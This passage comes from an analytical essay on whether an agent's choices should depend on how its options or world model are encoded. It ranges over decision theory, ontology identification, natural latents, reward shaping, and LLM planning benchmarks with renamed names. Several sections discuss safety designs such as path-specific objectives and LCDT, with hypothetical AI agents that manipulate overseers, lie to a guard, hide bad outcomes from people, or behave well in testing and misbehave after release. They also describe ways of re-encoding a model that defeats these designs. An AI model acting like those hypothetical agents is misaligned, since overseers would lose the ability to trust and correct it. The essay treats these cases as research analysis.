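This can badly misdescribe a shopper who knows how the seller arranged the options. Suppose a wine menu branches into red and white, then into dry and sweet, and lists each group from cheapest to most expensive. Someone who wants the cheapest sweet red can follow two branches and take the first wine, without comparing any two wines. On menus arranged this way, the procedure is extensional, because it always picks the same wine from the same set.

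Unless the options are arranged helpfully, a chooser needs memory to make choices that don't depend on their order. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, models a chooser who reads a list one item at a time and moves between a limited number of mental states. A shopper who takes the first item above a threshold needs only one state, "nothing good enough yet". A maximizer has to remember the best item so far, so it needs almost as many states as there are possible items. Salant proves that any rule that uses fewer states than maximizing sometimes chooses differently when the order changes.

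### Preferences over programs

An agent that misses an equivalence may still have orderly preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) describes such an agent, who ranks programs of the form "if t, then a, else b" instead of Savage's functions from states to outcomes. Here t is a statement about the world, called a test, and a and b are actions or further programs.

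The agent also has a theory, a set of tests she takes to be true. Two programs are equivalent for her if they lead to the same actions in every case her theory allows. The main axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of programs. If both lists lead to the same actions equally often in each case her theory allows, she can't prefer every program in one list to its counterpart in the other. When each list contains one program, the axiom makes her indifferent between equivalent programs.

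Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with complete preferences satisfies cancellation exactly when she ranks programs by expected utility for some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. The states can be the cases her own theory allows, including some that a better-informed modeler would exclude.

One of their examples is home insurance. To add some numbers, suppose policy A pays $100,000 in case of damage, and policy B pays the same for storm damage, fire damage or other damage. The agent treats "damage" and the three specific kinds as separate tests, and her utility equals dollars.

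| Case | Her probability | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damage" and one of the specific kinds are true | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only one of the specific kinds is true | 1% | $0 | $100,000 |
| None is true | 97% | $0 | $0 |

Policy A is worth $2,000 to her and policy B is worth $3,000, so at a price of $2,500 she buys B but refuses A. The middle row describes a house with storm damage but no damage. Her theory allows this row because she hasn't noticed that "damage" is true exactly when one of the other three tests is. If she adds this equivalence to her theory, she can discard the row. The probability of damage then becomes 2/99, so each policy is worth about $2,020 and she refuses both. For someone who already knows the equivalence, the 1% she gave the middle row measures how much the wording affected her.

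Other equivalences follow from logic alone. Suppose one ticket pays if "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is true, and another if "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))" is. The tickets pay in the same cases, though few people would see this at a glance. In the basic theory every state obeys the laws of logic, so the agent must value the tickets equally. Blume and colleagues therefore also allow states in which one condition is true and the other false, and the representation theorem still holds.

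Philosophers call such states impossible possible worlds. The economist Barton Lipman used them in 1999 to model agents who are not logically omniscient, meaning they don't know everything that follows from what they know. According to Blume and colleagues, Lipman starts from the agent's preferences given each piece of information she might receive, and treats the most complete pieces as worlds. But if worlds can break the laws of logic, there can be a world in which every statement is true, including both t and "not t". That world is compatible with any list of statements the agent accepts, so to exclude it she needs a separate rule that no world makes both t and "not t" true.

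David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's 2010 theory of framing instead treats a description as a partition of the states. The wording of policy A divides the possibilities into damage and no damage, while policy B lists three kinds of damage separately. Ahn and Ergin build on support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's psychological account in which an event can seem more likely when its parts are listed. On this approach, the agent can value B more without believing that a storm might damage her house and yet cause no damage.

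Letting the agent have her own states makes it easy to count her as maximizing expected utility. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski that, in a finite problem, any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies a monotonicity condition fits expected utility for some choice of states and outcomes. This resembles the problem with Maurice's holidays, where enough distinctions between outcomes could make any preferences consistent. But the agent's theory still restricts her preferences, because if it excludes a case, she must not care what a program would do in that case. An observer could test this.

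### Irrational or only limited

A dealer who knows that the two policies are equivalent can take money from the agent in the example. The agent would accept $2,100 for promising to pay $100,000 in case of damage, because she expects the promise to cost her $2,000. She would also pay $2,900 for the dealer's promise of $100,000 in case of storm, fire or other damage. The two promises cancel out, and she has lost $800 for certain. Like the investor's money pump, this loss has little bearing on whether an agent who can't work out the equivalence is irrational.

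Rice's theorem is only a partial defense for an agent that misses equivalences. No procedure can recognize every equivalence and still make useful choices, so missing some of them can't be enough to make an agent irrational. But for any particular pair of equivalent programs, some procedure recognizes the equivalence, if only because its designer wrote that pair into the code. The theorem therefore doesn't excuse missing an obvious equivalence when the stakes are high. An agent that could have compared the two insurance policies with a moment's thought and didn't was careless, while one that can't decipher an encrypted copy of its own program seems merely limited.

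Some experimental evidence suggests that people use simple rules because of limits on computation. In Banovetz and Oprea's *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (2023), subjects abandoned simpler rules for optimal ones when a computer kept track of past events for them. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects all chose the better pair of bets when the addition had been done for them.

Blume and colleagues take no position on whether missing an equivalence is irrational. Under their framework, an agent seems to be at fault only if she treats two programs differently even though her own theory makes them equivalent. But working out which cases a theory allows can be very hard. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. An agent could therefore violate cancellation because she ran out of time. She is more clearly irrational if she has already recognized the equivalence,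 learns nothing from the wording and still prefers one of the programs. Bermúdez, however, would defend some preferences of this kind.

An agent who takes full account of her limits may still have good reason to let her choice depend on the encoding. Salant shows that a chooser with only a few mental states maximizes expected utility by using a version of the threshold rule in which the threshold changes with the items seen so far. Such rules favor items near the start of a list, and moving an item to the very end can also get it chosen. Whoever orders the list therefore has some influence over the choice. In 1981 American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time. Smaller airlines accused American and United, which owned the two largest booking systems, of manipulating the order, and the US government began to regulate the displays.

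## Goals defined over the parts of a world model

An agent with unlimited time and memory could still have reason to care how its model divides up the world, because its goal may be about one of the parts. Much of what people want concerns latent variables, which are quantities inside a world model that are neither inputs nor observations. For example, parents want their children to be happy, but nobody observes happiness directly. This is probably the best argument for letting a choice depend on more than the observations a model predicts.

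### Diamonds in a sealed box

Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible. It has 10 grams of carbon in a sealed box that it can never open, and it can use one of two presses, each of which turns some of the carbon into diamond and leaves the rest as graphite. The agent observes only the reading of a scale under the box. Two models divide the 10 grams differently between diamond and graphite.

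| | Scale reading, both models | Diamond in model M | Diamond in model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press 1 | 10 g | 7 g | 4 g |
| Press 2 | 10 g | 4 g | 7 g |

M and N predict the same observation for each press, so they are extensionally equal if only observations count as output. But the agent should use press 1 if M is true and press 2 if N is true. This example adapts one from Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), where the best action depends on which of two hypotheses is true and no experiment can distinguish them.

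Real diamonds are rarely hidden this completely. If the agent could open the box, M and N would predict different observations for that action, so the agent could open it and learn which model was true. But the agent would still need to know which part of each model represents the diamonds.

### Finding the diamonds in a program

The web article *ontology identification* explains why this is hard for an agent like AIXI. AIXI uses its candidate programs only for their predictions and does not examine how they work inside. An accurate program presumably represents the diamonds somewhere, but there is no general rule for finding that representation. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

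A designer could instead require every hypothesis to have the same format. Suppose each one lists the atoms in the universe, marks carbon with a 6, and records which atoms share bonds. The utility function could then measure diamond by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. But the universe follows quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic. According to *ontology identification*, the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the evidence would describe a giant computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would try to increase diamond in the universe containing that computer and would ignore the diamonds around itself.

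The commonsense fix is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. Even this takes some judgment, because a goal written before the discovery of neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts. Another idea is to allow only causal networks as hypotheses, so that the goal can refer to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds". That fails if the best network simulates some other program.

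### Replacing the model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for adapting an agent's utility function U, defined over the states of its old model, when the agent adopts a new model. The procedure searches for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution, written U∘φ.

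To find φ, de Blanc adds a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For any action and any state of the new model, translating the state into the old model, predicting the action's result there and translating back should give nearly the same distribution as predicting the result in the new model. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and translated states should produce similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch by relative entropy and uses a computer search to look for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

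In his example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten searches, φ matches the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. It matches the middle cell with the old second or third, with probability of about one half each. The agent still goes to the right end, as one would hope.

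The result is less convincing for other goals. If the old second cell was worth 10 because it had a chair, and the old third cell was worth 0, the new middle cell is worth about 5, even though it either has a chair or doesn't. The searches also reached several local optima, so the translated goal can depend on where a search starts.

A worse problem comes from de Blanc's requirement that the labels of the states make no difference. Suppose a vault contains either diamond or graphite, and no observation ever reveals which. One button turns diamond into graphite and graphite into diamond, and another does nothing. Even if the new model is an exact copy of the old one, φ can pair diamond with diamond or diamond with graphite, because the buttons work the same way under both pairings. An agent that wants diamond and believes the vault contains graphite would press the first button under the correct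 pairing, but would leave the graphite in place under the wrong one.

In the press example, φ is unambiguous but does not depend on what the new model implies about diamonds. If the agent moves from M to N, φ matches the states that press 1 leads to, so the agent keeps using press 1 even though press 1 yields less diamond according to N.

### The pointers problem

The old and new models can also belong to different minds. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considers an AI that tries to help a person whose goals depend on latent variables in the person's model. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it plans with that model, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. For example, if someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do to help that person.

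Trying to avoid the difficulty by having the AI satisfy people's estimates of how well things are going can lead it to hide bad outcomes from them. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People give low ranks to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, so the AI learns to keep massacres out of the news. People's behavior is also a poor guide to what they value, because it depends only on their estimates and doesn't show how much they care about things they can't affect.

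People can also care about things they will never check. Wentworth imagines that we pay someone to engrave our names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would not want a technician to leave the names off, even though we might never find out.

Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to someone's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing. "Tree" is more likely to correspond to something because trees form a repeating pattern, so an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with very different concepts could use that pattern to make predictions.

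### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which such a translation must exist. Alice and Bob have different models but assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. In each model, X₁ and X₂ must be independent given the model's latent variable, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent will determine hers, whichever latent he uses.

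She has that guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called natural. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium, and the latent is its temperature. We can determine the temperature almost exactly by measuring either region, and once we know it, learning the details of one region gives us almost no further information about the other. The goal of keeping the gas at 20 degrees therefore carries over to Bob's model, whatever concepts he uses for gases. A goal about a single molecule has no such guarantee.

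The proof is short:

1. If Alice's latent is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about it.
2. Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain that information too.
3. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂.
4. Alice's guarantee has to cover both of these choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent.

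The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first had a majority of heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Many latents are not natural. If two witnesses each report an event correctly 90% of the time, neither report determines whether it happened, so the event is not a natural latent of the reports. The amount of diamond in the sealed box isn't a natural latent either, because the scale reads 10 grams however much the box holds.

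The guarantee also depends on how one groups the observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of a bicycle that each show its color. If someone puts both photographs in X₁ and a weather report in X₂, the color is no longer redundant, because the weather report doesn't reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the grouping, so their theorem covers changes of latent variables but not this kind of re-encoding.

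### Utility functions over the agent's own structure

Some designs deliberately make the agent's choice depend on the parts of a world model, usually to remove a dangerous incentive. One approach starts with a Cartesian world model, which draws a boundary between agent and environment. The model contains environment states, observations, the agent's internal states and its actions, along with four maps that connect them. "Execute" gives the effect of an action on the environment, "observe" gives the resulting observation, "orient" updates the agent's internal state, and "decide" picks the next action.

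A consequential agent has a utility function over the states, observations and actions. A structural agent has a utility function over the maps, so it can prefer one "decide" map to another for its own sake.

The difference between consequential and structural agents could matter when an agent seeks a human overseer's approval. A consequential agent might win approval by persuading the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A structural agent adopts the "decide" map that the overseer would approve of most. It has no direct reason to tamper with the overseer, who would disapprove of an openly manipulative map. However, the agent might still adopt a map that only looks safe.

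Redrawing the boundary between agent and environment can defeat this design. Suppose a robot sends each observation to a server and performs whatever action the server returns. The "decide" map is the whole policy if the agent includes the server, but if the agent is only the robot, the map is just "do what the server returns", and anything the overseer might object to is in the environment. The machines and their behavior are the same either way. In the extreme case, an agent that regards the whole universe as part of itself has no separate "decide" map to care about, and its utility function becomes one over environment states.

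### Ignoring some causal paths

Another approach makes an agent ignore some of its effects. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. Let Z be the delicate part and ā some default action. The agent evaluates an action a by the utility that would result if it did a while Z developed as it would have after ā. This is equivalent to cutting every path from the action to Z in a causal graph. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control Z as a means to its goal.

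In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river.

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person stayed put, so the short path seems worthless and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The objective therefore removes the agent's reason to change the person's position but doesn't make the agent protect it.

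With path-specific objectives, designers don't have to work out how good each delicate state is. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues found that these objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the agent's unintended effects on the delicate part are harmless.

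The design can fail when the model is finer. Suppose the designer replaces the person's position with two variables, "someone is blocking the path" and "someone is in the water". Barging clears the path and puts the person in the water. If the designer marks only "someone is in the water" as delicate, the agent ignores that variable but can still count on clearing the path, so it barges and collects 10. Both models are accurate about the available actions. The designer could mark both variables as delicate, but would have to notice that "someone is blocking the path" matters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the variables is difficult when it is unclear "how to carve up reality".

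### Ignoring influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes "lonely CDT" (LCDT), a version of CDT meant to prevent deception. Before deciding, an LCDT agent looks for causal paths from its decision to any other agent's decision, or to its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It then gives those decisions probabilities that don't depend on what it does.

For example, suppose a guard will open a door with probability 0.9 if the agent lies to him and 0.5 if it tells the truth. A CDT agent that wants only to get through will lie. An LCDT agent might assign a 0.6 probability to the guard opening the door whatever it tells him, so it has no reason to lie.

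The design can also make bad intentions easier to catch. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is still in testing. Misbehaving in a test earns 1 and ends the game, while misbehaving after release earns 4. An agent that plans ahead will sometimes behave well in the hope of reaching release. An LCDT agent assumes its behavior in tests can't influence the overseer, so it considers only the case after release and misbehaves in tests too.

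The drawback is that an LCDT agent sees no point in asking a human to open a door. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests using such agents mainly to simulate other systems.

The post also describes a re-encoding that defeats the design. If the model represents the guard as ears, nerves and muscles, and labels none of them as an agent, there is no link to cut. The model still gives a lie a 0.9 probability of opening the door and the truth 0.5, so the agent lies. A commenter on the post adds that in a learned model, a single variable might cover both the vases and the people in a room, and it is unclear whether to label it as an agent.

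### Counting the utility function as part of the model

One could object that goals like "maximize the diamonds" don't violate extensionality, because the agent's model must include the utility function. The model then gives each action an expected utility, and a procedure that uses only these values is extensional. For the diamond maximizer, M gives the presses values of 7 and 4, and N gives them 4 and 7, so M and N aren't equivalent. As with Jeffrey's formula, regrouping the hidden states doesn't change the values.

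In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy develops this idea for an agent that is still learning about the world. The agent's goal is a reward function r on the states of one fixed model. Every hypothesis comes with a map ι from its own states to those of the fixed model, and a state s has reward r(ι(s)). The agent can change its mind about which hypothesis is true without reinterpreting its goal, because each hypothesis includes its own map.

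This seems the right way to treat goals about diamonds. Such goals are a good reason to reject "same observations" as the standard of equivalence, but they don't require a choice to depend on how someone writes the model. The difficulty is supplying ι. De Blanc tries to compute a map of this kind from the structure of two models, and a designer who receives only a black-box program has no such map.

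Kosoy's earlier proposal needs no such map. It treats two states as equivalent if every course of action would produce the same probabilities of observations from either one, and it requires equivalent states to have the same reward. These rewards are defined in any model that predicts observations. The agent does not have to observe them while acting. For example, it could care about paperclips in a shuttered box, even if opening the shutter would ruin them, because it could open the shutter and look. Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the time the experiment began.

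Under this proposal, the agent can't care about the difference between M and N. Kosoy compares caring about such differences to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not it exists. But the proposal excludes some sensible goals. Suppose a bodyguard robot could save someone by blocking a bullet that would destroy the robot. If the robot's observations after its destruction are always the same, all the states after its destruction count as one state with one reward, so the robot can't prefer that the person survives. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser might supply the missing preferences, but most people would rather have a bodyguard whose goal already includes those preferences.

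One could make path-specific objectives and LCDT extensional in the same way, by counting the labels "delicate" and "agent" as part of the model. This is less convincing because the labels belong to particular variables, and another accurate model may have no matching variables. If any label can count as content, invariance rules out nothing, just as when options include their own frames.

A defender of these designs therefore needs a test for what is delicate, or what is an agent, that applies to any accurate model. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that good models may contain the concept of an agent by default, because a model such as a language model has to reproduce many texts that use the concept. If agency were a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, the label "agent" could be translated between models. Such a translation seems less likely for "delicate", since Farquhar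 and colleagues describe deciding what is delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

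## AI planners and language models given re-encoded problems

It is uncertain whether a label such as "delicate" can still apply after a change of model, but a planner's best choice provably stays the same under some simpler changes. The proofs concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard way of writing a problem in reinforcement learning. In an MDP, taking action a in state s brings a reward R(s, a) and leads to each next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The goal is to maximize the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and γ is a number below 1.

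### Merging states that behave alike

A bisimulation is a partition of the states in which, for each action, any two states in the same cell have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each cell. A planner can then treat each cell as a single state.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells with a charger at each end. Reaching a charger brings a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. Cells 2 and 4 are mirror images, but no bisimulation merges them, because going left reaches a charger from cell 2 and not from cell 4. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes a more general kind of map, the MDP homomorphism, which can also rename the actions differently in each state. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) gives the definition. A map f translates states and a map g_s translates the actions available in s, and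 the smaller MDP has rewards R̄ and probabilities P̄ such that

R̄(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a),

P̄(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = the probability that a leads from s to some state that f translates as f(s′).

In the corridor, f merges cells 2 and 4, while g translates "left" in cell 2 and "right" in cell 4 as "toward the nearer charger". In both cells, moving toward the nearer charger is worth 1 and moving away from it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

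Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto proved in 2001 that optimal values always carry over in this way. The proof starts at the end, where no steps are left and every value is zero. If the values with n steps left agree, the values with n + 1 steps left agree too, because the rewards match and each merged state is as likely to come next in one MDP as in the other. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that they also showed the best policy for the smaller MDP, translated back, is a best policy for the original. In the middle cell, "left" and "right" translate as the same action, so the robot may take either.

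The conditions are so strict that if the right-hand charger gives 1.01 instead of 1, the two halves of the corridor no longer merge. Researchers have developed approximate versions for such cases, and *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a broader class of simplified models, including some for problems that have no bisimulation or homomorphism.

### Changing the rewards

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called shaping. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever it steps from cell 3 into cell 2. Walking from cell 3 to the left charger is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. But stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + …, or about 2.63, so the robot never charges.

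Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If cell 2 has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has 0, entering cell 2 from cell 3 earns 0.45. Going back costs 0.5 one step later, which also counts as 0.45, so the loop earns nothing.

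In general, along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every term except the first cancels with one in the next bracket, leaving a final term after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ), that shrinks to zero as n grows if the potentials are bounded. So every policy's value from s₀ changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) gives the same result for single actions, showing that the optimal value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s).

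If the task ends after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, so final states need a potential of zero. If the right-hand charger had a potential of 2 and all other states had 0, a robot in cell 2 would walk to the far charger, worth 0.81 × (1 + 1.8) ≈ 2.27, instead of the one beside it, worth 1.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some MDP. Their proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which transitions are possible. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to some cases where the designer has partial knowledge. The guarantee is for a fixed potential, but shaping signals now often change during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

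Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it still affects what an agent does before it has found that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards that starts from different estimates of the actions' values. If training stops early, the shaped and original rewards can therefore produce different behavior.

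### Changing how the policy is written

A learner usually stores its policy as adjustable numbers, and the same policies can be written with different numbers. Suppose an agent chooses between o1, worth 1, and o2, worth 0, and takes o1 with probability p. One program might store p, and another might store x, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Ordinary gradient learning changes the stored number in proportion to how quickly the expected reward rises as that number increases. For a small step size α, the first program raises p by α. The second raises x by αp(1 − p), which raises p by αp²(1 − p)². When p is 0.1, the first program raises p more than 100 times as fast as the second.

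Natural-gradient learning, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, removes this difference by dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the action probabilities respond to the stored number. The Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)) for p and p(1 − p) for x, so both programs raise p by αp(1 − p).

The same happens with many numbers. Let g be the gradient, F the Fisher information matrix and J the matrix that turns small changes in the new numbers into changes in the old ones. In the new numbers, the gradient is Jᵀg and the Fisher matrix is JᵀFJ, so the update is (JᵀFJ)⁻¹Jᵀg = J⁻¹F⁻¹g, which J turns back into the original update F⁻¹g. This requires J and F to be invertible, and the programs agree exactly only in the limit of small steps. For example, with α = 1 and p = 0.5, the first program moves p to 0.75 and the second moves it to about 0.73.

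### Changing the rules of reinforcement learning

In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) ask whether the choice of formal framework for reinforcement learning matters. Suppose someone wants to use agents built for framework F in framework G. A transformation turns each F agent into a G agent and each G environment into an F environment. One converted agent must outperform another in a G environment exactly when its original outperforms the other's original in the converted environment. For example, if G allows only even rewards, a wrapper can halve each reward before the agent receives it.

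One paper proves that transformations preserve rankings of agents when environments "vote" on which agent is better, given suitable rules for what counts as a majority. It leaves open whether this also holds for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which also depends on the choice of reference machine.

They then compare four frameworks, which differ in whether agents may act at random and whether environments may respond at random. Exactly 5 of the 12 possible transformations between frameworks exist, and no pair can be transformed in both directions.

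One of the proofs takes two agents, one of which does better than the other in some environment. An agent that may act at random can imitate the better one with probability 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. This gives an endless series of agents, each better than the last but all worse than the one they imitate. In a framework without randomness, where rewards are whole numbers, each converted agent's total reward is a whole number. An endless rising series of whole numbers can't stay below a fixed number, so there is no transformation. Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result holds when rewards can be fractions, so it may depend more on the restriction to whole numbers than on any deep difference between the frameworks.

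### Reordering a classical planner's input

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. It usually reads the task in PDDL, a formal language for specifying operators (kinds of action), the conditions each one requires and its effects. In Blocksworld, where a hand stacks blocks, the operator "pick-up" requires the block to be clear and on the table, and the hand to be empty.

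Neither the order of these conditions nor the choice of names affects which plans work. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) proves this for object names. If a one-to-one renaming turns the start and goal of one problem into those of another, it also turns every plan that solves the first into one that solves the second.

Reordering can still affect planners that have limited time. In a 2002 study, *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2011) shuffled the operators and their conditions ten times for each of 410 problems. Each of the 13 planners solved some problems in only some of the orderings, from 14 problems for the least sensitive planner to 167 for the most sensitive. Some planners make random choices, so the order may not have caused all of the variation.

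In *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by running each test three times, taking the median, and fixing the planners' random seeds where they could. They gave 12 planners 260 problems from a 2014 competition, with 50 random orderings of each domain. The table shows how many problems some of the planners solved with the best and worst ordering for each domain.

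| Planner | Best orderings | Worst orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Arvandherd | 151 | 121 |
| Cedalion | 145 | 144 |
| Jasper | 133 | 96 |
| Probe | 104 | 67 |
| Freelunch | 57 | 56 |

These are extremes, so two typical orderings would differ less, but the choice of ordering could still change the result of a competition. Probe, which ranked eighth by its median score, could have come second with favorable orderings or eleventh with unfavorable ones.

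Vallati and colleagues think the main cause is tie-breaking. A planner often finds several equally promising states and explores whichever comes first, which depends on the order of the operators. Cedalion and Freelunch may be less sensitive because they are built on Fast Downward, which sorts the operators alphabetically before it starts. But this sorting means that renaming the operators could change the order in which the planner considers them.

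A designer can keep a planner from depending on names by leaving them out of its input. *GADAR* (2026) describes a planner that learns from a graph of the task, and renaming the task's operators, objects or other elements doesn't change the graph. After every change to the graph format, an automatic test renames everything in a task and checks that the new graph is identical to the original.

### Mystery Blocksworld

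Renaming has a much larger effect on language models, which learn from how words are normally used in text. Howe and Dahlman mention that a 1998 planning competition already included logistics problems with meaningless names. The best-known test of this kind for language models is Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names in Blocksworld with unrelated words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack".

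Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them, but none solved 5% of the same problems in Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, and 37.3% when the names were random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop in a logistics domain, from 94% to 52%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every Blocksworld problem in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

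Adding a worked example to the prompt also changed scores on plain Blocksworld, lowering Llama 3.1 405B's from 62.6% to 47.3% and raising Gemini 1 Pro's from 0.5% to 11.3%. The two prompts aren't strictly equivalent, because an example adds information. But it adds nothing about the problem to be solved, and a reliable planner shouldn't do worse with it.

### Newer models

Later models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they have since updated with newer models. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. The researchers also made a second version of every task, replacing all the names with random strings.

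| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best classical planner solved 234 problems. Corrêa and colleagues use this figure for both versions because, they argue, renaming doesn't affect such planners. That is nearly right, although alphabetical sorting could make a small difference.

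The totals probably understate how often renaming changes the result, because gains offset losses. With random names instead of ordinary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 18 fewer tasks across seven of the domains but 4 more in Transport, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 4 more in Blocksworld. Gains and losses can also cancel within a domain. A better measure of invariance would count the tasks a model solves in only one of the two versions, as in Howe and Dahlman's study, and compare that with how often its result changes when it tries the same version twice.

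Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens (the units of text in which it reasons) on the renamed tasks. In its reasoning, it often identified a familiar domain, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, despite the random names, so it may have been drawing on similar tasks from its training. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with ordinary ones, so identifying the domain can't explain most of its success.

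Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the predicates and actions in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The final rise, from 37.5% to 40%, is only one more problem solved. The overall fall is clearer, and it can't be due to harder problems because the shortest solution to each problem stayed the same.

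### Names chosen to mislead

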